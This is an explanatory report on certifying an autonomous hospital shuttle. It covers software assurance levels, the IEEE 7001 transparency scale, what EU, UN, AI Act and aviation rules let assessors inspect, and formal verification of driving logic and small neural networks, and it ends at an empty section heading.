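Aviation already sets different requirements for different pieces of software. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the standard that aviation authorities generally accept for aircraft software. A safety assessment first identifies the worst failure each piece of software could contribute to. The severity of that failure determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the maker must meet. An objective is a result the maker must demonstrate, such as that the source code agrees with the design. Some objectives also require what DO-178C calls independence, meaning that someone other than the author of the work must check it.

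| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within a decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
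| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level C has 36 more objectives than level D. At level D the maker mainly has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, while at level C it must also review the detailed design and the source code. Level A, which covers the most dangerous software, requires nearly the same evidence as level B. It adds only two objectives, but a second person must do twelve more of the checks. That person may be a close colleague of the first, so even level A does not by itself provide independent assurance.

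IEEE 7001 has no comparable table linking severity to a level. *IEEE P7001* says only that safety-critical systems would in general need higher levels than others, so the certifier has to make the link. For the hospital shuttle it could go part by part:

- **Passenger information screen.** A fault here confuses people, and a description of the screen's functions is enough.
- **Doors.** A fault could trap or drag a passenger. The certifier needs the source code of the door control and the means to repeat its tests.
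- **Perception and planning.** A fault could kill several people. The certifier needs the source code, the test materials, and the make-up and origin of the training data.

The certifier needs to see the training data for a perception system because the test coverage measures used in aviation mean little for a neural network. Processing a single image can run nearly every line of the network's code, so a maker could report nearly 100 per cent statement coverage after one test. The network's decisions depend on its weights, which are learned from the training data.

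The screen would move up the list if passengers relied on it in an emergency, for instance to learn which door to use. Severity depends on how people use a part, which the certifier can't learn from a block diagram.

### Assessing a system that already exists

The second process, the System Transparency Assessment, starts from a finished system. For each audience, the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property each level requires. The result is a score for each audience, with the supporting evidence.

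*IEEE P7001* uses an imaginary teddy bear called RoboTED as an example. It has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, crawls, and talks through an internet chatbot. An earlier risk assessment found that it kept no event log, and the transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added one. On that assumption, RoboTED reaches level 2 for every audience except the general public. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes.

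Assessing the shuttle would follow the same routine, with more at stake. Suppose the maker claims that the certifier can repeat all of the maker's verification work. The assessor should pick a braking test, rebuild the software from the supplied source code, run the test and compare the result with the maker's. If the build needs a tool the maker has not provided, the claim fails, however many files the maker has handed over. The assessor should also record which software version the score applies to.

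The assessor compares each score with the level in the specification or, if there is no specification, with a level that suits the risk. A low score therefore doesn't automatically count against a system. For example, level 2 may be enough for a robot that waters plants.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. The shuttle company could write a passenger manual, show the certifier nothing and truthfully advertise a compliant vehicle. *IEEE P7001* acknowledges that a bare statement of compliance would mislead, and says that a system should be described by its full set of scores. A hospital that writes "must comply with IEEE 7001" into its contract therefore requires very little, and should instead name the audience and the level, as in "level 3 for certifiers".

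A score also shows that something is present, but not how good it is. One maker might describe its validation in a twelve-page summary of successes and another in a full record with every failed test, yet both could count as descriptions. RoboTED's level 2 with certifiers, for example, is based on descriptions of the system and a certificate under a European standard for the safety of electric toys. That standard is much more relevant to an overheating battery than to a child coming to believe that the bear loves her, though the risk assessment included both hazards.

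Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, a review for the European Commission's research service, found a related weakness in a late draft. Two experts assessed the document separately and then agreed on a verdict. They thought its levels were well defined and testable on the whole, but that words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed sharper definitions for different assessors to reach the same result. They also doubted that anyone could assess the highest levels systematically. A certifier can remedy the vagueness by writing acceptance tests like the one for nextVac's model, which replace "a model is available" with "the model agrees with the robot to within 10 per cent".

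Learned components cause a harder problem, because the top levels may require techniques that engineers don't have. *IEEE P7001* gives the example of the higher levels of verification and validation for systems that learn, which were still a subject of research in 2021. The lack of methods is a bigger difficulty than the lack of access, since a certifier who has the training pictures, the weights and the training code may still lack a way to reach a justified conclusion about pictures that nobody has tested. Repeating the training is also awkward, because random choices in the procedure and small differences between computers can produce a slightly different network.

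Language models can now easily produce fluent answers to users' "why" and "what if" questions, the other example in the paper. But a fluent answer may not match the real cause of the behaviour, and the paper warns that explanations can make people overconfident.

The paper accepts that some levels are out of reach but argues that an assessment is valuable "even–and especially–if" it exposes gaps in learned systems. It considers an honest low score a kind of transparency. This is convincing for an assessment, because knowing about a gap can change the certifier's decision. A certifier who learns that nobody can verify the shuttle's pedestrian detection beyond the tested cases can narrow the operational design domain, require a separate runtime monitor that stops the vehicle, or refuse approval.

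The reply works less well for a specification. A maker who promises a level that no known technique can deliver will either miss it or quietly reinterpret it, which the vague wording makes easy. Soler Garrido and colleagues pointed out that the European Commission wanted consolidated, robust methods in the standards supporting its AI Act, and judged some of the top levels too experimental for that purpose. A specification should therefore commit the maker to supplying materials it can certainly provide, such as the training data and its history, and list the unanswered technical questions separately.

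### Use since 2022

IEEE published the finished standard in March 2022 and lists it as active. IEEE makes standards inactive if they go ten years without revision, so this one needs a revision by about the end of 2031. Its drafters had hoped for a family of more specific standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare, and said that one sign of success would be that these standards appeared. None is listed among the working group's projects, and IEEE's page for the standard shows no current projects for the group.

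There is little public evidence that the scale is being used. OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no examples of use, though users are invited to submit them. This is only weak evidence that the scale is neglected, because submission is voluntary and companies have little reason to publish a mediocre score. But makers and certifiers who adopt the scale will find few worked examples to copy beyond the imaginary vacuum cleaner and the teddy bear.

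The standard may have more influence through other documents. Soler Garrido and colleagues scored how well the draft covered the requirements of the AI Act, which was still a proposal, on a scale where 1 meant full coverage. The draft scored 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for information to users. They recommended that European standards bodies look for ways to reuse the draft's material on logging and incident investigation.

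## What the rules let an assessor inspect

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, so the certifier's right to inspect the hospital shuttle's internal workings has to come from the European Commission's approval law, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. Part 2 of its Annex III sets out what the maker must document and what the authority must check. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the law in March 2026, mainly to deal with valet parking. It replaced only one paragraph of Part 2, on suppliers, so the rules on documents are still those of 2022.

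### What the maker hands over and what it keeps

The manufacturer prepares its documentation in three parts. The information document is a form with brief entries that accompanies the application and becomes part of the approval. The formal documentation package goes to the authority, which uses it as the reference for its checks. The manufacturer keeps the remaining material, which the regulation calls confidential, but must make it available for inspection, for example at its engineering offices.

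| Subject | What the authority receives | What it can inspect at the maker's offices |
|---|---|---|
| System layout | A list of all units, a diagram of how they connect, the signals between them, and how each sensor is mounted | Analysis of problems between the driving system and other systems, such as the brakes |
| Perception | Its place in the diagram, and a list of every sensed variable with its working range and its effect on behaviour | Analysis of situations in which the system misreads its surroundings |
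| Decision-making | A "characterisation" of it, and an explanation of the control strategies | Analysis of the decision process, including emergency manoeuvres and traffic rules |
| Software | The outline architecture, the design methods and tools, and evidence of how the maker arrived at the driving logic | No separate entry |
| Hazards | The safety measures in the design, such as a back-up system | The hazard analysis, worked both from hazard to design and from design to hazard |
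| Tests | The approach, the choice of scenarios, and the results with their uncertainty | The full plans and results, with the acceptance criteria |

The assessor may therefore have to travel to read the hazard analysis, the most useful document for validation. The assessor should arrive with questions drawn from the documentation package and note the version of everything it reads, since the regulation requires the technical service to list the versions it inspected. The maker must keep the analysis open to the authority after approval as well, so the authority can still consult it if the shuttle hits someone two years later. Both sides must keep their documents available for ten years after production of the type ends.

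### How little "decision-making" can mean

The regulation does not define "characterisation of decision-making", so a maker could submit a box labelled "planner" with one arrow going in and one coming out. It could also write a page on each kind of decision, giving the inputs, the options and the order of priorities. For the Uber car in Tempe, an assessor could have learned from a full account, but not from a box labelled "path prediction", that the software gave no goal to objects in the class "other" and delayed braking for a second in an emergency.

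The maker must also show evidence of how it "determined the realisation of the ADS logic" (ADS means automated driving system). Almost the same words appear in older UN rules on electronic steering and braking, which date from when engineers wrote all such logic by hand. For hand-written logic, the evidence would be design models, reviews and a trace from each requirement to the code. A learned component gets its logic from training, so the equivalent evidence would be the training data, the training objective, and the maker's reasons for choosing one trained version over another.

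That reading is sensible, but the maker can dispute it. Part 2 never mentions source code, training data or model weights. Its only provision on learning requires the maker to document the data processing if the system uses "continuous learning algorithms", which keep learning in service. The provision does not cover a network that the maker trained once and then froze.

The assessor still has some leverage. The authority must verify that the maker has implemented the design it describes, and it need not grant approval until it is satisfied. It can refuse to accept the shuttle company's claim about pedestrian detection without seeing the network's training data. This is weaker than a right of access, though, because a maker can choose which national authority to apply to and may prefer one that asks for less. The certifier should settle in writing what the maker will disclose before the maker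 applies.

### A check that needs only a calculator

Even the material the maker hands over can expose a problem before anyone visits a test track. Part 1 of the annex sets a threshold for people who step into the vehicle's path. The vehicle must avoid them if the time to collision, measured when they enter its lane, is longer than

*T* = *v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

Here *v* is the speed, *β* the deceleration, *ρ* the delay before the brakes act and *τ* the time they take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers are all seated and belted, the regulation assumes *β* = 6 m/s², *ρ* = 0.1 s and *τ* = 0.3 s. At the shuttle's 15 m/s, *T* is 1.25 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.5 s, which corresponds to a distance of 22.5 m.

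The shuttle's specification gives a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 5 m/s², so it needs 27 m to stop. If a woman steps out 25 m ahead, the rule requires the shuttle to avoid her, provided she was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. With braking alone, it would hit her at about 16 km/h. A lower speed limit does not help, because the threshold shrinks as the speed falls. The shuttle reacts more slowly and brakes more weakly than the regulation assumes, so it misses the threshold at every speed. The maker has to improve the reaction time or the brakes, or show that the shuttle can steer round her safely. Under the regulation, these thresholds also apply in all environmental conditions, and in the wet the shuttle brakes at only half the assumed rate.

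The assessor needs two figures from the documentation to find this out. Whether the figures are true is a matter for the track.

### Spot checks and the tests that follow

Nobody can read the whole file, so the regulation requires "targeted spot checks". The assessor must use them to establish that the safety argument is understandable and logical, and that the maker has built it into the system's functions. The assessor also checks that the validation plans were thorough enough and that the maker completed them.

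A good spot check follows one danger from the hazard analysis to the test results. The assessor might choose pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. The regulation includes this among its example scenarios, and Uber's design left it out. She finds the danger in the hazard analysis, then looks for the design measure that addresses it, the software function that carries out the measure, and the test and its result. If any of these is missing, she checks more dangers of the same kind.

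The number of checks matters too. Suppose the hazard analysis has 400 entries and the trail is broken for 20 of them. A random sample of 20 entries has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one broken trail, and a sample of 60 has about 96 per cent. Targeting entries improves the odds if the assessor can guess which are weak, but an assessor who only does that will not read the entries that everyone considers safe, so it would be wise to pick some at random.

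The authority must ask for tests of specific points that arose from the assessor's review of the documents, and the technical service carries out or witnesses these tests. In normal operation, the service tests selected functions on a track and the vehicle's general behaviour in real traffic. It also simulates failures by feeding in the output that a broken unit would produce. For the shuttle, it could replace the perception unit's output with an empty road and check whether any other part of the system detects the error. Other tests cover difficult cases for perception and decision-making, such as an object that is hard to detect or an absent remote operator.

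Failure tests are designed for systems with separate units. An end-to-end system may have no signal between perception and planning that the assessor can falsify. The assessor can then tamper only with the system's inputs and outputs.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, which makes it harder for the maker to tune the shuttle to known tests. Some tests are compulsory where they fit the operational design domain. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and the test is also run with objects such as a ball or a shopping bag nearby. The maker can use simulation for other evidence, but not to replace these physical tests.

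In each case the result must match the maker's description. This requirement favours vague descriptions, because no test could disprove a claim like "the shuttle responds appropriately to pedestrians". Before booking the test track, the assessor should insist on a specific claim that can be tested, such as the distance at which the shuttle detects pedestrians at night.

Tests can cover only a tiny part of what the maker has to show. The regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target for market introduction. A hundred shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take 25 years to reach that total. An approval test lasts days or weeks, so the authority has to rely on the maker's reasoning for the rest, and needs to see enough of that reasoning to challenge it.

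### The audit of the maker

A maker needs a certificate for its safety management system to get type approval for the shuttle. The authority or its technical service audits the processes for managing requirements, testing, tracking failures, fixing them and releasing software. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time that the maker still meets the conditions, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the maker does not correct immediately. An expired or withdrawn certificate affects the approval of every vehicle type that depends on it, and the authority may eventually withdraw those approvals too.

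The audit lets the assessor learn things about the organisation that the vehicle's documents do not show. Uber's test operators knew that people crossed the road between junctions, but the design never took this into account. An auditor could ask the shuttle company to list the last ten hazards its test drivers reported and show what the engineers did about each one. The regulation supports this request because it requires effective communication between the departments responsible for safety, cybersecurity and other relevant disciplines.

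The maker must also show that it holds regular "independent internal process audits", for instance every two years. These audits don't provide independent assurance, because the auditors work for the maker. A more basic limit is that an auditor who only checks whether the company follows its procedures won't find faults in the procedures themselves, such as a poor way of selecting training pictures.

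The 2026 amendment widened the group of firms that the system must cover. The original text referred to suppliers, but the European Commission now requires arrangements with any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the driving system, including service providers and the maker's own sub-organisations. For the shuttle, this includes the company that wrote the driving software and probably the one that staffs the remote control room. The duty falls on the shuttle company, so its contracts should let the assessor see the software supplier's records. Otherwise, the shuttle company may be responsible for a component whose history it can't document.

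### Matching the papers to the vehicle, and the assessor to the work

An inspection is worth little if the vehicle on the road runs different software from the version inspected. The regulation therefore requires an identifier for the software relevant to the approval. The vehicle may carry this identifier, but if it doesn't, the manufacturer declares the software versions to the authority. The vehicle's record of each event, such as an emergency manoeuvre, must also show which software was present at the time.

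A unit's identification must change when a software change alters the unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". An engineer can usually tell whether this has happened if the software uses written rules, but it is less clear when a neural network is retrained. The shuttle company could replace the weights without changing any code and argue that the unit still does the same job of detecting pedestrians. But the new network may miss people the old one detected. An assessor should ask the maker to treat every new set of weights as a new version, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require this.

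Assessors must be competent in two standards: ISO 26262, which covers dangers from faults, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers dangers that arise when a system has no fault but performs inadequately, such as by failing to detect a person. They must also be able to make the link to cybersecurity, and to prove their competence with qualifications or training records. These requirements don't include machine learning. An assessor can therefore meet all of them without knowing what to ask about a training set, and wider access would then do little good.

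### The UN rules of June 2026

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted both of its texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The texts differ in legal status, but as of early December 2026 neither gives an assessor any rights by itself.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is an agreed text under a 1998 treaty. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after the vote on such a text, each party to the treaty is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of it into its own law, and a party that finds it cannot do so gives the forum written notice of the reason. Canada, for instance, needs a domestic regulation first, according to Bennett Jones' law firm briefing *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous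 Vehicles*. GlobalAutoRegs records that China told a meeting in January 2026 about a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 treaty, remains a draft during the six-month objection period that began on 30 July 2026. If it is adopted, it will enter into force that day, according to the United Nations, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date. No authority can yet grant an approval under it, so the shuttle company still has to apply under the EU regulation.

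Anyone preparing for No. 185 should read the proposal, WP.29/2026/137, together with WP.29-199-07. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the latter changed the fallback requirements and data recording specifications.

Both texts require a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. Sidley describes the safety case in the draft global regulation as a set of claims, arguments and evidence, and notes that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. The maker must also submit to an audit of its safety management system and show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. Bennett Jones adds that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and can't rely on learning that modifies it in real time. This ban helps the assessor because the network she examines will stay the same until the maker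 issues an update.

Under a safety-case regime, the evidence an assessor sees depends heavily on what the maker chooses to argue. If the shuttle company claims that its network detects people with drip stands because the training data included thousands of them, that data is evidence, and she can ask to examine it. If the company relies on test results alone, it can say that the training data is not part of its case. She can reply that the argument is too weak without the data, but only if she knows enough to recognize the weakness.

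### What the guidance adds

A guidance and interpretation document accompanies both UN texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, and lists guidance on evidence among the document's purposes. A working party submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's session that month. An earlier draft stated that it introduced no new obligations, so an assessor can use the guidance to show what good evidence looks like but can't refuse approval just because a maker departed from an example.

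GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals for the wording of the guidance. One would have makers explain how they determined what counts as a competent and careful driver, and how they applied that standard. They could use several approaches, none of which would be presumed better than the others. The assessor would then have to inspect the choice of comparison as well as the result, since a shuttle may look safe compared with one group of drivers but not with another.

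Some small proposed edits to the part on safety management would make it easier for an assessor to do a poor job. One drops the word "effective" from a sentence about communication channels. Another replaces the expectation that makers actively develop competence through structured training with a reference to the existence and maintenance of training plans. The stated aim was to streamline the text. But an auditor can confirm within minutes that a plan exists, and needs much longer to find out whether anyone learned from the training.

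A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Until the forum fixes these mismatches, a maker and an assessor can disagree in good faith about what the assessor should check.

Another British paper, written with the country's approval authority, considers letting a supplier obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. The supplier would then not have to repeat the same assessment for every vehicle type. The paper also warns that firms might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, the shuttle's software supplier might show everything to its own assessor but give the shuttle company only a certificate. The people assessing the complete vehicle would then be unable to find out what assumptions about the brakes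 were built into the software.

Rules for learned components are still under discussion. Japan has proposed to identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments. The Netherlands has presented an "AI management system", a set of audited company processes covering data, model development and changes. It would give auditors a reason to look at training data, which the EU vehicle rules do not. Its supporters also want to avoid product-specific AI tests and repeated approval of model updates. The certifier would therefore see more of the process but might lose the chance to examine each new network.

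### Three other regimes

The EU's AI Act gives much more explicit rights of access, but they do not apply to the shuttle. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lists motor vehicles and aircraft among the products to which most of its duties do not apply directly. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those products. The duties do apply to machinery, which is on a different list. A hospital robot that uses a learned component to detect people and stop could be covered if machinery law also requires an outside body to assess it.

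That outside body, called a notified body, may have full access to the training, validation and test datasets where this is relevant and necessary for its work, including by remote connection. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run tests itself if the maker's don't satisfy it. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. This order makes sense when a certifier can learn more from a description of the data than from ten million weights, but is less helpful when the quickest way to test a suspicion is to run the model on new pictures.

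The 2024 text applies these duties to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Amendments can change the date and the list of products, so a robot maker should plan from the current consolidated text.

Aviation authorities have a broader right to inspect. European law requires certificate applicants to give the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) access to their documents, records, data and processes. Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, the maker submits at least a plan, an index of the software's configuration and a summary of what it achieved, and keeps the source code and detailed test records available for review. The arrangement resembles the one for the shuttle, except that it clearly covers the source code.

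EASA published the second issue of its guidance on learned components in March 2024. In it, the agency asks for "learning assurance", which extends normal software checks to the data and the training. The applicant defines the conditions in which the component will work, shows that the data represents them, records how it trained and selected the model, and tests the result. The applicant then tests the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its behaviour. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act without human oversight. It isn't binding. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first set of formal specifications.

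US vehicle makers self-certify their vehicles and submit no file for approval before sale. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists the federal government's tools as safety standards, exemptions, defects and research, with the states sharing oversight. According to its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA has examined how 81 of its standards apply to new designs such as vehicles with automated driving systems. Many of those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and a vehicle can meet them without anyone outside the company examining how it recognises a pedestrian.

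NHTSA can demand a wide range of records when it investigates a possible defect. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Other federal activity is moving toward lighter regulation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NHTSA asked which of its standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose.

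### Who can see what

The table shows what an assessor can expect under each regime. "Given" means the maker must hand the item over, and "inspect" means the maker must let the assessor examine it on request. For No. 185, the entries on code, data and weights follow from how a safety case works, since the assessor has the strongest claim to see these items where the maker's argument relies on them.

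| Artefact | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | AI Act, for products it covers | European aviation | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Given, in outline | Given, as part of the system description | Given | Given, in outline | Inspect, only in an investigation |
| Source code | Not mentioned | Depends on the safety case | Not mentioned for notified bodies; market authorities may inspect as a last resort | Inspect | Inspect, only in an investigation |
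| Training data | Not mentioned, except data processing for systems that keep learning | Depends on the safety case | Description given; inspect the datasets where necessary | Inspect | Inspect, only in an investigation |
| Model weights | Not mentioned | Depends on the safety case | Inspect, as a last resort | Inspect | Inspect, only in an investigation |
| Logs | Description given; data readable through a standard port, subject to other law | Data retrievable through a standard interface | Test logs given; authorities may request operating logs | Inspect | Inspect, only in an investigation |
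| Test results | Description given; inspect the full plans and results | Given, as evidence in the safety case | Given | Summary given; inspect the full records | Inspect, only in an investigation |

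## Verifying the decision logic

Access to code or weights helps assessors only if they can draw conclusions from them. Tests cover only a sample of situations, but formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether a property holds in every case that a model of the system allows. How much formal verification can establish depends on whether the system makes decisions using written rules, a neural network, or a neural network with a simpler safeguard around it.

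### Exploring every state

The usual method for verifying written rules is model checking. A program called a model checker works out every state the system can reach and checks whether the property holds in each one.

Suppose two rules govern the shuttle's departure. At the departure time, the software closes the doors and then sends the command to drive off. If something blocks a door, the software reopens it. Each rule passes its own test, but the property to verify is that the shuttle never moves with a door open.

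The model checker starts with the shuttle standing at the stop and tries every possible next event from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. In one of the resulting sequences, the doors close, the software sends the drive command, a bag catches in a door, the door reopens and the shuttle moves off. A tester could easily miss the half-second in which this can happen. The model checker prints the sequence as a counterexample, and the engineer can change the rule so that a reopening door cancels the drive command.

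If the search ends without a counterexample, the property holds for the whole model. But the search may take too long to finish, because each added variable multiplies the number of states. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion.

### Checking an agent's reasons

Some designers write the high-level decisions as a goal-based agent, a program that stores goals, beliefs and intentions and chooses actions by rules that refer to them. A belief is an entry in memory that the program treats as true, such as "the limit is 30 km/h", and an intention is a plan it has selected. Because the reasons are explicit, an assessor can include them in the properties to be verified. Fisher and colleagues recommend this structure because verification can then cover why the system acts as well as what it does and when.

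For the shuttle that drove at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h street, the assessor could ask for proof that the agent never chooses a speed above the limit it believes to apply, unless it also believes that speeding is the only way to avoid a collision. A model checker can prove this property by checking every combination of beliefs, but it can't establish that the beliefs are true. If the map's limit is too high, the shuttle may speed and still satisfy the property.

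Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer contains feedback loops, such as those that keep the shuttle in its lane. The rules layer applies written rules, such as stopping at a red light. The principles layer handles situations that the rules don't cover or where following a rule would do harm. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, this layer decides whether the shuttle may use the wrong side of the road to get past.

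Each layer needs different evidence. Control engineers already have mathematical methods for verifying feedback loops, and a model checker can check rules once someone has written them precisely. For the principles layer, the certifier needs to see which rules the software may break, in what circumstances, and how the maker ranked the possible harms. The framework doesn't require the three layers to be separate pieces of software, so the assessor should ask which part of the code decides that a rule no longer applies.

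Verification also requires rules written in a form that a computer can check. According to Fisher and colleagues, existing standards mostly lack such rules because their writers assumed that readers would be people with common sense. Regulators would have to state which rules the system must obey, what overall behaviour they expect, and what the system must never do, including things too obvious to mention to a human operator.

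Regulators would also have to state how much the system must do. An air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, and a shuttle that never leaves the station satisfies every property of the form "never hit anyone". The certifier therefore needs at least one property that requires progress, for instance that the shuttle eventually sets off once the doors are shut and the road is clear.

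Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for missing requirements by examining how authorities license people for the same job. The tests don't always transfer. A written exam works for human drivers because they can't memorise every answer without understanding some of them, but software could store all the answers and be unable to apply any. Licensing also leaves out whatever examiners take for granted. Nobody tests whether a driver will realise that an unfamiliar grinding noise means something is wrong, so the shuttle's maker has to write that requirement from scratch.

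### Twelve hours for one vehicle

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied model checking to a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven leader. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader for permission. The leader orders the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back, and agrees to the request once the gap is about 17 metres. The joining driver then changes lane, automatic speed control closes the distance, and automatic steering starts when the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away. The obvious danger is that a vehicle changes lane before there is a gap.

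They express the matching safety property in a logic of time and belief:

□ ( G *join platoon* → ( ¬D *change lane* W B *leader has agreed* ) )

The symbol □ means "at all times", ¬ means "not", and W means "unless". G marks a goal, D an action and B a belief. So the property requires that, while the agent has the goal of joining, it does not start to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. Other properties require, for example, that automatic steering stays off unless the agent believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead.

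The model checker analyzed the actual agent code that drove the vehicles in a simulator. Checking the agent in a single vehicle took around 12 hours because the model checker had to try every combination of beliefs and incoming messages. Checking the whole platoon this way was not feasible.

For the platoon, Kamali and colleagues built a simpler model that kept the timing and left out the agents' reasoning. Engineers had estimated 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change and 5 to 15 seconds each for adjusting the gap and closing up. A second model checker verified the properties for a leader and three vehicles in less than 3 seconds. One property was that a vehicle which completes the joining procedure does so within 50 to 90 seconds.

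The 12-hour check allowed messages to arrive after any delay, including delays that would never occur on the road. This simplification is safe because a property that holds for the larger set of behaviours also holds for the real ones, although the checker may report a failure that could never happen.

An assessor who receives such a proof needs the agent's source code, the exact properties proved, the model of the surroundings, and evidence that the timing model matches the code. The last two are easy to overlook. Kamali and colleagues built their timing model by hand, and they say that their guarantee depends on a correct description of the environment. They also left the speed and steering controllers to the usual methods of control engineering.

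The assessor should also ask what the maker left out to make the proof possible. The verified platoon code omitted the procedures for coping with delayed communication, including one that would dissolve the platoon if the delay became too serious. Adding them created so many states that the checker could not verify any property. A real platoon would need those procedures, so its maker would have to find another way to verify the code.

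*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) reuses the agent program with minor changes, without verifying the earlier properties again. Its modular method was meant to allow this, but a certifier should see the argument for why the changes can't affect the earlier results.

### Proving a bound on a small network

A neural network has no rules to read, but it is still arithmetic, so a tool can calculate limits on its output. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units compute

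*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

and its output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. The function max(0, …), known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so no amount of testing can prove it.

The quickest method computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does *h*₂. Adding the two ranges gives *y* ≤ 2, which is true but too loose, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same inputs and can't both be positive.

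Splitting the problem in two recovers that fact:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so *y* ≤ 1 and the requirement holds.

The range method is *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but *incomplete*, meaning that it can fail to prove something true. An assessor therefore can't tell from a "not proved" result whether the network is safe. A complete method, which splits whenever it has to, always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

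The difficulty is the time this can take. Each ReLU is either on (passing a positive number) or off (giving zero), so a network with *n* ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. In the example, one split settled both units, but a network with 300 units could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than any computer could check.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splits. When *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2, nor max(0, −*z*) above (−*z* + 1)/2. The two lines sum to 1, which proves *y* ≤ 1 without a split. The leading tools use bounds of this kind first and split only where they are too loose.

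If the requirement had been *y* ≤ 0.9, a complete tool would have returned a counterexample such as *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, for which *y* = 1. Anyone with the network can confirm the counterexample in one calculation. A proof is much harder to confirm, because it may rest on millions of cases that only the tool has examined.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known early application was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and were considering replacing it with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

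Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a fault between the simulated points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead checked ten properties over continuous ranges of inputs. Each network had 300 ReLUs, but the method often had to split only about a tenth of them to settle the rest. The slowest property to prove was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Proving it for 41 of the networks took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and the tool ran out of time on the other four.

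Two of the failures are useful to a certifier. One property required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and 35 networks broke it. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. So the property was wrong, and an assessor who sees "failed, accepted" in a file should ask who accepted it and why. In the other failure, the tool found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table. This was a real fault, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

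### What the tools can do in 2026

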